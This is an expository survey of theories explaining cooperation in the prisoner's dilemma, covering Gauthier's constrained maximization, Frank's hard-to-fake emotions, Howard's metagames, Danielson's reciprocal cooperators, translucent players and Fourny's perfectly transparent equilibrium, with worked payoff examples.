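In 2017, Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski gave an axiomatic account of behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma based on *magical thinking*, which they define as a player's belief that her choice influences her opponent to make the same one. They treat this belief as a cognitive error, and argue that their model fits observed behaviour better than its rivals. They also extended the model to other symmetric two-player games.

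Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus object that Daley and Sadowski infer a belief in causal influence from what may be only a belief in correlation. This distinction affects whether a cooperator has made a mistake. If Rose thinks that handing over her cap will make Bill hand over his, she is wrong. But she may well be right if she thinks only that people like her tend to do what she does, and a causal decision theorist would then have to fault how she uses the belief instead of the belief itself. She hands over her cap in either case, so an economist can't tell from her choice alone which of these she believes.

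## Visible dispositions: Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Bill's choice may also depend on Rose's because he can tell what sort of person she is. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) built a theory of morality on this possibility in *Morals by agreement*. He was answering the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees why people make agreements but asks why anyone should keep one when they would benefit from breaking it. Gauthier replied that Rose should first ask which *disposition* would benefit her most, because other people may treat her according to the disposition she has.

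### Two dispositions

A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever brings her the highest payoff, given what she expects others to do, so in the running game she always defects. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, so there she cooperates with people she recognizes as constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else.

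Constrained maximizers needn't care about each other. They also differ from straightforward maximizers who cooperate for the sake of future rewards. If both players know which round is the last, a constrained maximizer will still cooperate in that round with another constrained maximizer, while a straightforward maximizer won't.

The agreement can be hypothetical. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that players who can't communicate ask what they would have agreed to if they could have made binding contracts. Rose and Bill would clearly have agreed to swap caps.

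Gauthier compares the two dispositions by asking which gives Rose the higher expected payoff, holding other people's dispositions fixed. He calls the choice between them a heuristic device, so Rose need never actually have made it. He thus uses the ordinary standard of rational choice to defend a disposition that sometimes departs from that standard.

### When everyone can see

Suppose first that dispositions are fully transparent and that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. Gauthier considers two arguments, which Sobel examines in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (online 2020).

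The first argument is for straightforward maximization. Suppose Bill will cooperate with probability *r*. If Rose is a straightforward maximizer, she gets 3 when he cooperates and 1 when he doesn't, so she expects 1 + 2*r*. If she is a constrained maximizer, she gets 2 when he cooperates and 1 when he doesn't, so she expects only 1 + *r*.

The second argument takes into account that Bill can see Rose's disposition. If she is a straightforward maximizer, nobody cooperates with her and she gets 1. If she is a constrained maximizer, other constrained maximizers cooperate with her, and she expects 1 + *r*.

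Gauthier accepts the second argument. The first assumes that Bill's choice is independent of Rose's disposition, just as the dominance argument assumes that it is independent of her act. A causal decision theorist can agree with Gauthier, because a visible disposition can cause Bill to cooperate. But the second argument assumes that everyone is one of Gauthier's two types. A person who cooperated with everybody would still give a transparent straightforward maximizer a payoff of 3.

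### When people are partly visible

Gauthier thought that real people are only translucent. To work out when constraint benefits them, he rescales the payoffs so that a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1, the exploited cooperator gets 0, and each player gets *u*″ from mutual cooperation and *u*′ from mutual defection. Dividing the running game's payoffs by 3 gives *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3.

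Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind, so that he exploits her. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) follows Gauthier's calculation step by step. If nobody cooperated, everyone would get *u*′. A constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ when she meets another and they recognize each other, and loses *u*′ when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. She therefore expects

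*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ whenever he takes in a constrained maximizer, so he expects

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Dividing the gains and losses by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) shows that constraint pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′ / [*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator to what she gains from mutual cooperation. It is always greater than 1, so constrained maximizers must be more likely to recognize each other than to misjudge a straightforward maximizer. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

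In the running game, constrained maximizers expect to do better than straightforward maximizers when *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. This means *p* must be more than three times *q* if half the population are constrained maximizers, and more than eleven times *q* if only a tenth are. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, then in the original payoffs a constrained maximizer expects 1.3 and a straightforward maximizer 1.2 when *r* is ½. When *r* is ¼, they expect 1.05 and 1.1, so the straightforward maximizer does better. Their expectations are equal when *r* is 1/3.

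Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation. Gauthier assumes that if two constrained maximizers fail to recognize each other, both defect. But one may recognize the other without being recognized, and then she cooperates while the other defects. In the running game such accidents raise the average payoff, because the two players get 3 between them instead of 2. If each constrained maximizer independently recognizes another with probability *a*, each expects 1 + *a* from the encounter. Constraint is then advantageous under the same condition as before, with *a* in place of *p*. When *a* is 0.8, both recognize each other only 64 per cent of the time, but constraint is as advantageous as if *p* were 0.8.

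### Can everyone choose at once?

Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single rational person who enters a population of rule-followers. Gauthier holds everyone else's disposition fixed, but if the others are rational they are choosing their dispositions too. With full transparency, they face this game:

| | Bill is constrained | Bill is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
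| Rose is constrained | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rose is straightforward | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If dispositions are transparent, Rose can't lose by choosing constraint, and she gains if Bill chooses it too. But she can lose if they are only translucent. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, two constrained maximizers expect 1.8 each and two straightforward maximizers get 1 each. If the players differ, the constrained one expects 0.8 and the straightforward one 1.4. Each player therefore does best by choosing the same disposition as the other.

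Gauthier accepts that constraint isn't advantageous in what he calls a world of Fooles. He claims that a community in which most people are constrained will sustain itself and is better for everyone. The calculation supports both claims, but it doesn't show how the first constrained maximizers could prosper. When people choose dispositions, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem, which is easier to solve but still requires Rose to have some reason to expect others to be constrained maximizers too.

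### Why carry out the act?

Suppose Bill has seen that Rose is a constrained maximizer and has irrevocably decided to hand over his cap. Rose can now gain nothing more from her disposition. She gets 3 if she keeps her own cap and 2 if she hands it over, so why should she hand it over?

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh describes Gauthier's argument as having two steps. The first is that it is rational for Rose to acquire the disposition, because it brings the best results she can practically achieve. The second is that once she has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics accept the first step more readily than the second.

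Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of why the second step may fail. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally. In the same way, Rose might be better off with a disposition that leads her to act irrationally.

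Gauthier held that the rationality of an act depends on the rationality of the disposition behind it. In his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", he proposed a narrower test, under which a person should keep an assurance if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never given it. Rose's cooperation passes this test, because she gets 2 by cooperating and would have got 1 if she had never been disposed to cooperate. Carrying out a failed threat usually doesn't pass, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if he had never made it. Spohn's advice to drink Kavka's toxin relies on a similar idea, that a rational agent sticks to a decision that was worth making.

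A critic will say that Rose is comparing 2 with a 1 she can no longer get and ignoring a 3 she still can. Gauthier can answer that if she were the sort of person who would take the 3, Bill would have seen it and kept his cap. Both are right, but the critic is talking about what Rose can get now, and Gauthier about what kind of person gets to choose between 2 and 3. Gauthier's argument shows that Rose has reason to become someone who won't reconsider, but not that someone who does reconsider after Bill has decided would be making a mistake by keeping her cap.

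One possible solution is to say that Rose's disposition consists in new preferences, so that she most wants to hand over her cap. The act then needs no separate defence, but she no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, just as she wouldn't if she were altruistic enough. By 2013, Gauthier himself had stopped describing rational cooperation as a constraint on maximization.

### Binmore's objection and the problem of mimics

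Binmore, who rejected the symmetry argument, also objects to what he calls the fallacy of the transparent disposition. He doubts that people can commit themselves in advance to a way of playing, and that others can tell that they have. Gauthier needs both claims. If both were true, Rose and Bill would be playing a larger game in which they first choose their commitments. Cooperation could be an equilibrium of that game, but this wouldn't make it rational in the prisoner's dilemma itself.

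Gauthier can accept much of this, since his argument is about people who can make such commitments. In 1993 Binmore made the stronger charge that Gauthier's theory is inconsistent with the logic of game theory. He is right if a player's payoffs simply represent what she would choose in the game, because a player who cooperates then can't have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden avoids the inconsistency by interpreting payoffs as the preferences a person reveals in decisions that involve no other rational agent. Rose may prefer two caps to one in that sense and still cooperate with Bill, so Gauthier's claim is coherent on this interpretation, though not necessarily true.

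Binmore's doubt about whether people can recognize each other's dispositions is harder to answer, partly because straightforward maximizers have a reason to disguise themselves. A mimic who could fool everyone would get 3 from each constrained maximizer he met. In the earlier example, half the population were constrained, *p* was 0.8 and *q* was 0.2. If better disguises raise *q* to 0.3, *p*/*q* falls to about 2.7 and constrained maximizers do worse than straightforward ones.

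Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers have good reason to become better at detecting insincerity, since their disposition is of little use otherwise. They could also demand more evidence before cooperating, but they would then miss some chances to cooperate with each other. Suppose this caution lowers *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 and *p* from 0.8 to 0.5. Constrained maximizers now expect 1.2 and straightforward maximizers 1.1. The advantage of constraint is still 0.1, but everyone is worse off. How well people can predict each other's choices is a question for experiments.

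### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) offers a mechanism that Gauthier's theory lacks. A person known to blush when she lies has an advantage in situations that require trust, because others can believe what she tells them, even though a blush can embarrass her by exposing a lie. Frank argues that tastes of this kind can solve problems in which people need to bind themselves to acts that will later look unattractive.

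Suppose Rose would feel guilty if she exploited a cooperator, and the guilt would lower her payoff by 1.5. Keeping both caps is then worth 1.5 to her, less than the 2 she gets from a swap. If Bill defects, she has nothing to feel guilty about and still prefers to defect. She therefore behaves like a constrained maximizer, and she has a reason to cooperate when the time comes. Counting only the caps, she also does better than someone who feels no guilt, as long as cooperators can tell the two apart.

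Guilt is useful in this way only if a person without it can't easily pretend to have it. Frank argues that emotions show in signs that are hard to produce at will, such as blushing. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he compares these signs to the deep croak of a large toad, which other toads can trust as a sign of size because a small toad can't easily produce it.

Signs that are hard to fake can still be faked, and looking closely at a stranger takes effort. Frank concludes that honest and dishonest people will coexist. To see why in the running game, suppose that a cooperator can give up ½ a unit of payoff to identify other cooperators with certainty and pair up with one. She then gets 2 − ½ = 1.5. If she doesn't look and a share *h* of the population are cooperators, she expects 2*h*, so looking is worthwhile when *h* is below ¾.

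Below that level, cooperators look and get 1.5, while defectors can pair only with each other and get 1, so the cooperators' share grows. Above it, cooperators stop looking. Defectors then expect 1 + 2*h*, which is 1 more than cooperators expect, so the defectors' share grows. The population therefore settles at around three-quarters cooperators. If looking reduced a cooperator's payoff by only 0.2, it would settle at 90 per cent.

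In Gauthier's model, *p* and *q* are fixed. If dispositions with higher payoffs spread, his population moves towards one extreme or the other, depending on which side of the threshold it starts. Frank's cooperators look at others more carefully when fewer people are honest, which keeps some of each type in the population. This result depends on people being able to look more closely when they need to. If looking reduced their payoff by more than 1, cooperators who looked would do worse than defectors, and cooperation would die out.

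### Cooperating if the other would

Even if dispositions are visible, the constrained maximizer's rule may be circular. Suppose Rose's rule is to cooperate provided that Bill would cooperate if she did. If Bill has the same rule, each player's choice depends on the other's. Two players who imitate each other could both cooperate or both defect, and their rules don't determine which. If Rose imitates Bill while Bill does the opposite of what she does, no pair of choices fits both rules. The difficulty remains if the rules refer to dispositions instead of acts. To recognize Bill as a constrained maximizer, Rose has to know whether he would cooperate with constrained maximizers like her, which depends on whether he would recognize her as one.

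In the 1960s Nigel Howard (not the Howard who set out the symmetry argument) avoided the loop by arranging conditional strategies in levels. He called the resulting games *metagames*. At the lowest level, Rose and Bill each cooperate or defect. At the next, Bill chooses one of four policies for responding to Rose's act: always cooperate, always defect, imitate her, or do the opposite. At the third level, Rose chooses a response to each of his policies. A strategy can refer only to strategies on the level below, so it never refers back to itself.

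Mutual cooperation first appears as an equilibrium at the third level. Suppose Rose cooperates if Bill imitates her, and defects against his other three policies:

| Bill's policy | Rose's act | Rose gets | Bill gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | defect | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Imitate Rose | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of Rose | defect | 3 | 0 |

Bill does best by imitating Rose. If he does, she does best by cooperating, because he would defect if she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every higher level also has an equilibrium in which each player gets 2. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

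Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, denied that metagames solve the paradox that both players do better if both play irrationally. Defenders of Howard pointed out that a player can plan a response to every possible policy without knowing which one the other player has chosen, just as an ordinary strategy doesn't require knowing the other player's future moves. Rose can make such a plan, but she can't carry it out unless she learns Bill's policy before she acts, which she doesn't in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

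Even when the players are transparent, Howard's theory doesn't settle who imitates, who responds to the imitator, or how the players agree on a level. The earlier objection to Gauthier also applies to it. If Bill's policy is only an intention that Rose can see, he gains by abandoning it once she has committed to cooperating.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with that objection by asking which agents it would be best to build. His players are computer programs that can read and run one another's code. A program can't reconsider, so a conditional strategy is a fixed part of the player rather than an intention the player might abandon. Danielson's "moral robots" did better than amoral ones in a tournament of games that included the prisoner's dilemma.

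Modeling the players as programs doesn't automatically remove the circularity, because two programs that each have to determine what the other will do may run forever without choosing. Danielson constructed an approximation to Gauthier's constrained maximizer that cooperates with its own copies, but it still can't be coherently paired with some programs.

He then found a disposition that does better. A *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if the other player would cooperate if she did *and* would defect if she didn't. A constrained maximizer makes only the first of these demands, so the two differ in how they treat someone who cooperates with everyone. The constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3. In the running game, the player named on the left gets:

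| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against constrained maximizer | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the four types are equally common, their average payoffs are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 respectively. The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and does better whenever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

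Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, illustrates the difference with two merchants. One always sells at a fair price, while the other does so only if the customer bargains. Gauthier protested that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson replied that kindness to unconditional cooperators indirectly supports the defectors who exploit them.

The running game supports his claim. Among constrained maximizers, unconditional cooperators also get 2 each, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once they make up more than half the population, a new defector expects more than 2 and can spread. Among reciprocal cooperators, unconditional cooperators always do worse than the people around them, so they never become numerous enough for defectors to spread.

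Philipps compares this policy to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He finds the reasoning appalling when the rabbits are people, and he concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. A reader who shares that reaction can prefer Gauthier's disposition on moral grounds, but Gauthier wanted to reach morality without assuming it. His method was to choose the disposition with the highest payoff, and by that standard he should have chosen Danielson's.

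## Translucent players and perfect prediction

For Gauthier and Danielson, Bill responds to the kind of player Rose is. He might also respond if she changes her mind. Suppose Rose intends to cooperate but believes that if she decided to defect instead, Bill might notice and defect too. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) work out which choices are rational for people with beliefs like this.

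Their opening example concerns two large firms, each of which can sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, *r*, and being sued brings a large loss, *p*. The directors discuss the decision in private, but it may leak. Suppose one firm expects the other not to sue, but believes that its own decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. It expects *r* − ε*p* from suing and 0 from not suing, so it should not sue if ε*p* exceeds *r*. If the loss is twenty times the gain, a 6 per cent chance of a leak is enough.

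In the running game, the leak must be much more reliable. If Rose is sure that Bill will cooperate unless he learns that she has switched to defecting, she gets 2 by cooperating and expects 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε by defecting. She therefore does at least as well by cooperating only if ε is at least ½. A causal decision theorist can accept both calculations, because the leak changes what the other player does.

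### What would happen if Rose switched

Halpern and Pass use a model they call a *counterfactual structure*. Like Bonanno's models, it has states and closest states, but each player also assigns probabilities to the states. Halpern and Pass suggest thinking of the closest state in which a player switches as the state reached once the chain of reactions to the switch has ended.

Rose works out what to expect from defecting as in Board's definition of causal rationality, but weighs each state by its probability. Suppose she considers three states possible:

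| Probability | What Bill does | What he would do if Rose defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | cooperate | notice and defect |
| 0.3 | cooperate | fail to notice and cooperate |
| 0.1 | defect | defect |

She expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 from defecting, so cooperating is rational for her. Halpern and Pass then ask what happens when players also believe each other to be rational.

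For translucent players it isn't enough that all are rational, all believe that all are, and so on, because that doesn't settle what Rose thinks Bill would do if she switched. She might believe that he is rational now but would respond to a switch by doing something foolish. Halpern and Pass say that a player *counterfactually believes* something if she believes it and believes that it would still be true whichever strategy she switched to. They then define levels of rationality:

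- A player is rational at level 1 if her strategy is rational given her beliefs.
- She is rational at level *k* + 1 if her strategy is rational and she counterfactually believes that all the other players are rational at level *k*.

*Common counterfactual belief of rationality* holds when every player is rational at every level. Rose must believe that Bill would still be rational if she switched strategies, but she needn't believe that she would be, because that would require all of her strategies to be rational at once.

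### Minimax domination

The main theorem identifies the strategies that players can use under this condition. A strategy *s* is *minimax-dominated* by another strategy *t* if the worst payoff from *t* is higher than the best payoff from *s*:

min π₁(*t*, *y*) > max π₁(*s*, *y*),

where each side ranges over all the strategies *y* still available to the other player. The strategies compatible with common counterfactual belief of rationality are exactly those that survive the repeated removal of minimax-dominated ones.

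The reason is easiest to see in a single round. If *s* is not minimax-dominated, Rose can believe that Bill will do what is best for her if she sticks to *s* and what is worst for her if she switches. Those beliefs make *s* rational. If *t* minimax-dominates *s*, no beliefs about Bill's reactions can make *s* better than *t*.

In the running game, Rose gets at most 2 from cooperating and at least 1 from defecting. Defecting therefore doesn't minimax-dominate cooperating, and cooperation survives. The same is true of every prisoner's dilemma, since these two payoffs are R and P, and R is always greater than P. But if Halpern and Pass also require that the other players' strategies and beliefs stay the same when one player switches, only defection survives, as in the standard analysis.

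The theorem allows defection as well as cooperation, so all four outcomes are possible, including those in which one player exploits another who expected cooperation. If each player knows what the other will do, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible. Exploitation is ruled out because a player who knew she would get 0 could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting.

Belief in the other player's rationality matters more in some other games. Suppose Rose and Bill each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one gets an extra ½. Naming 1 brings at most 1, while any other number brings at least 1½, so 1 is eliminated. Once 1 is eliminated, naming 2 brings at most 2, while any higher number brings at least 2½, so 2 is eliminated too. The process continues until only 10 is left.

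This game also shows which punishments a player may expect. If Rose and Bill both plan to name 2, each could stick to the plan for fear that the other would respond to a switch by naming 1. Common counterfactual belief of rationality rules out this fear, because naming 1 would be irrational for the other player. In the running game, a player can still fear that the other would respond to defection by defecting, because that response is rational.

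Halpern and Pass mention, but don't explore, a version in which a switch can change a player's beliefs about the others only slightly. The running game's threshold is again ½, so only defection would survive there unless a switch could lower the probability that Bill cooperates by at least ½.

### How likely detection has to be

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) replace this wide range of possible beliefs with two numbers. A player who intends to cooperate believes that each other player will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she defected instead, each of them would notice with probability α and defect in response.

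Suppose cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other *b*. As Capraro and Halpern (2014) show in the working paper behind the article, Rose expects β*b* − *c* from cooperating. If she defects she pays nothing, but Bill now cooperates only with probability (1 − α)β, so she expects (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is rational when

αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

In the running game *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so αβ must be at least ½ for cooperation to be rational. If Rose is 80 per cent confident that Bill will cooperate, she should cooperate only if she thinks the probability that he would notice a switch is at least 0.625. If she thinks that probability is below ½, she should defect even if she is certain that Bill intends to cooperate. If the benefit were ten times the cost, αβ would need to be only 0.1, and with a β of 0.8 an α of 0.125 would be enough.

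The condition matches the earlier one for conditional expected utility, because αβ is how much more likely Bill is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. Here, though, the difference arises because Bill reacts to her. He can react only to a switch from cooperation to defection, since Capraro and Halpern assume that she starts out intending to cooperate. They support this assumption with experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that many people cooperate by default.

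### Predictions for four games

In experiments, people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger, as the condition implies. Capraro and Halpern apply the same assumptions to three other games in which self-interest and the common good conflict.

In the *public goods game*, each of *N* players has a dollar and can put it into a pool. Every dollar in the pool pays ρ to each player, where ρ is less than 1 but *N*ρ is more than 1. Contributing is rational when αβρ(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If αβ is 0.2, this requires at least nine players when ρ is 0.4, and at least five when ρ is 0.6. A larger group helps because more people might notice that someone has held back, and each person who notices lowers that player's payoff. In experiments, contributions do rise with both ρ and group size.

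*Bertrand competition* works the other way. Several firms each set a price between a floor and a ceiling, and the cheapest makes the whole sale, or splits it with any firms that tie. Cooperating means charging the ceiling price, which pays only if every rival does so too. Suppose the floor is 50, the ceiling is 100 and β is 0.8. Charging 100 is then rational for one of two firms if α is about 0.5 or more. The minimum α is 0.72 with three firms and 0.97 with four. With five firms, charging 100 is never rational, because all four rivals will charge 100 only 41 per cent of the time, and charging 50 guarantees half as much as a successful high price. A higher floor also makes cooperation harder. In experiments, cooperation falls as the number of firms or the floor rises.

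In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each of them to claim an amount, say between 2 and 100 dollars. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, adding a bonus for the traveller who made it and subtracting an equal penalty for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Suppose Rose thinks that Bill will claim 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 2. If α is 0.25, claiming 100 is rational for her as long as the bonus is at most about 50 dollars. If α is 0.1, the limit is about 13. This also fits the experiments, in which people claim less when the bonus is larger.

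(The formula that Capraro and Halpern print for this game is too generous when α is below ½. It would let Rose claim 100 even if α were 0, when she would do better to claim 99 for any bonus above a dollar. The limits given here come directly from their assumptions, which still imply that a larger bonus discourages cooperation.)

To predict how groups will behave, Capraro and Halpern assume that a population contains people with every combination of α and β. As the benefit rises or the cost falls, cooperating becomes rational for more of them. This gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and nobody had measured α when they wrote. They also predict that people will cooperate more in the traveller's dilemma when the range of possible claims is wider, and that cooperation in Bertrand competition depends on the ratio of the floor to the ceiling. They believed nobody had tested either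 prediction.

### Beliefs instead of altruism

Most rival explanations of cooperation change the players' payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, for example, suppose that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model of the public goods game, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes if all players dislike being ahead strongly enough. How strong this dislike must be doesn't depend on the number of players, so the model gives no clear reason why larger groups should contribute more.

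Another approach is to leave the payoffs unchanged and suppose that people make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would lose them more. In any prisoner's dilemma, such players would cooperate less than half the time, because defecting always gives them a higher payoff. Yet nearly 80 per cent of people cooperated in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost.

Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, in which players care about the total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, accounts for all the same patterns as translucency. We therefore can't tell from these four games whether people cooperate because they care about others or because they feel observed.

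A better test is to tell Rose what Bill has chosen. She still has a reason to cooperate if she cares about him, but not if she only feared his reaction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that about 90 per cent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and only 63 per cent when they didn't. Translucency predicts a difference in this direction, but people who believe that similar players choose alike would also behave this way.

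The players in most of these experiments were strangers using computers, so nobody could have noticed a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring their expectations from everyday life, where facial expressions and gossip do reveal such changes. They cite findings that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous and less likely to litter. These findings are evidence that people feel more visible than they are, but not that they expect a stranger to match their defection.

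A false belief of this kind could last. Capraro and Halpern describe a *translucent equilibrium*, in which players are right about how often others cooperate and still find it rational to cooperate. Rose can correct her β from experience, because she sees what her partners do, but she can't correct her α this way as long as she never defects.

### Dupuy's perfect prediction

If Rose were fully transparent, Bill would correctly foresee whatever she did. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy explored this idea in papers on Newcomb's problem and on equilibrium in 1992 and 2000. He argued that an agent could have acted otherwise even if someone had predicted her act perfectly, because if she had, the prediction would have been different too. He called the resulting solution of a game its *projected equilibrium*.

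Dupuy conjectured that each game has exactly one such solution and that it is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), this is true of games in which the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy developed the theory for such games in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014).

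Hume's farmers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that if the first farmer walks away instead of helping, the game ends and both get 1. On the usual analysis he walks away, because the second farmer would not return his help.

With perfect prediction, refusal can't be the outcome. If the second farmer were going to refuse, the first would have foreseen it and walked away, so the second would never have had the chance. The first farmer therefore knows that helping will bring him 2, and he helps.

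A critic will point out that nothing stops the second farmer from refusing once his own corn is in. Dupuy has to answer that if the second farmer did refuse, the first would never have helped him, so this situation can't arise. The answer is consistent, but it requires the first farmer's foresight never to fail. A second farmer who thinks the first may have misjudged him doesn't have this reason to return the help.

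### Fourny's elimination procedure

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends the idea to games in which the players choose simultaneously. He assumes that in every possible world the players are rational and know the outcome. So if Rose had chosen differently, both players would have known the new outcome and would still have acted rationally.

His procedure removes outcomes, whereas Halpern and Pass remove strategies. In each round we work out the most that each player can guarantee, counting only the outcomes that remain, and remove every outcome that gives a player less. In the running game this takes two rounds:

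| Round | Cooperating guarantees | Defecting guarantees | Outcomes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | those in which one player exploits the other |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | mutual defection |

In the first round, suppose Rose knows that she will cooperate while Bill defects. She would have got at least 1 by defecting, so she isn't acting rationally. The same goes for Bill if he cooperates while Rose defects, so neither outcome can occur between rational players who foresee it.

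In the second round, suppose Rose knows that both will defect. If she had cooperated instead, she would still have known the outcome and acted rationally, so Bill could not have exploited her by defecting. He would have cooperated and she would have got 2, so it was irrational for her to defect.

Only mutual cooperation is left, and Fourny checks that it is stable. If Rose had defected, Bill would have known and defected too, so she would have got a payoff of 1.

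This last step relies on the claim that if Rose defected, both players would defect. But the second round has already shown that a rational player can't knowingly reach that outcome, and Fourny assumes that players are rational in every possible world. Rose's reason for cooperating thus depends on a world that his assumptions exclude. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), his technical report, treats this problem formally using "impossible possible worlds" where the laws of logic may fail. Functional decision theorists face a similar problem when they ask what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

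Fourny calls an outcome that survives every round a *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, a game has at most one such equilibrium. As long as two or more outcomes remain, some player can guarantee themselves a higher payoff than at least one of those outcomes gives them, so the procedure removes at least one more. The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, because any outcome that was better for everyone would also have survived every round.

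Fourny's equilibrium doesn't always exist. Suppose two people each choose whether to insist or give way. They get 2 each if both give way and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets 1. The first round removes the outcome in which both insist. Insisting now guarantees 3 to either player, and since no outcome gives 3 to both, the second round removes everything. Hofstadter's superrational players would both give way if they couldn't randomize, but Fourny's players would know that insisting would have brought them 3 instead of 2. When Fourny's equilibrium exists in a symmetric game, it is the same as Hofstadter's. He also reports a computer search of 12 million games with three strategies per player, about 9 million of which had an equilibrium of his kind.

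The procedure is most useful in asymmetric games, where Rose and Bill can't reason that they will do the same thing. Here is one of Fourny's examples, with Rose choosing the row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Centre | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Rose's dominant choice, and Bill's best response to it is Right, so the Nash equilibrium gives Rose 5 and Bill 6. In Fourny's first round, Rose can guarantee herself 5 and Bill can guarantee himself 3, which leaves only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6), with Rose's payoff listed first. Top now guarantees Rose 6, and Left guarantees Bill 8. Only Top and Left gives both players at least these amounts, and both do better there than in the Nash equilibrium. In other games, Fourny's equilibrium leaves one player worse off than the Nash equilibrium.

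The procedure uses only the order of each player's payoffs. Raising the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 300 would not change the result, because nobody can exploit a player who foresees it. Fourny finds full cooperation in his small versions of the public goods game, Bertrand competition and the Traveler's Dilemma, but in experiments cooperation varies with the size of the payoffs, so perfect prediction describes actual behaviour poorly.

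### Is it still the same game?

A critic may object that if Bill can notice Rose's change of mind and respond, they aren't choosing simultaneously. The four-cell table then leaves out some of their moves, and the right approach is to analyse the larger game that includes those moves, as Binmore argued about Gauthier's commitments.

Halpern and Pass consider writing out the larger game, which would require specifying how likely each leak is and how each player can respond. But the responses may also leak, as may the responses to those, without limit. It is also unclear what it means for Rose to intend to cooperate if she may revise her plan at any moment. Halpern and Pass prefer to keep the small game and represent leaks and responses through the players' beliefs.

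Suppose the leaks stop after some number of exchanges that both players know. From then on nobody can detect a change of mind, so each does best to defect, whatever has leaked before. If both foresee this, neither will expect the other's final choice to depend on what leaked, and detection no longer deters anyone. Rose has reason to fear detection only if there is no clear last chance to react, or if Bill does not calculate his reaction. He might, for example, cooperate by habit until he senses guilt.

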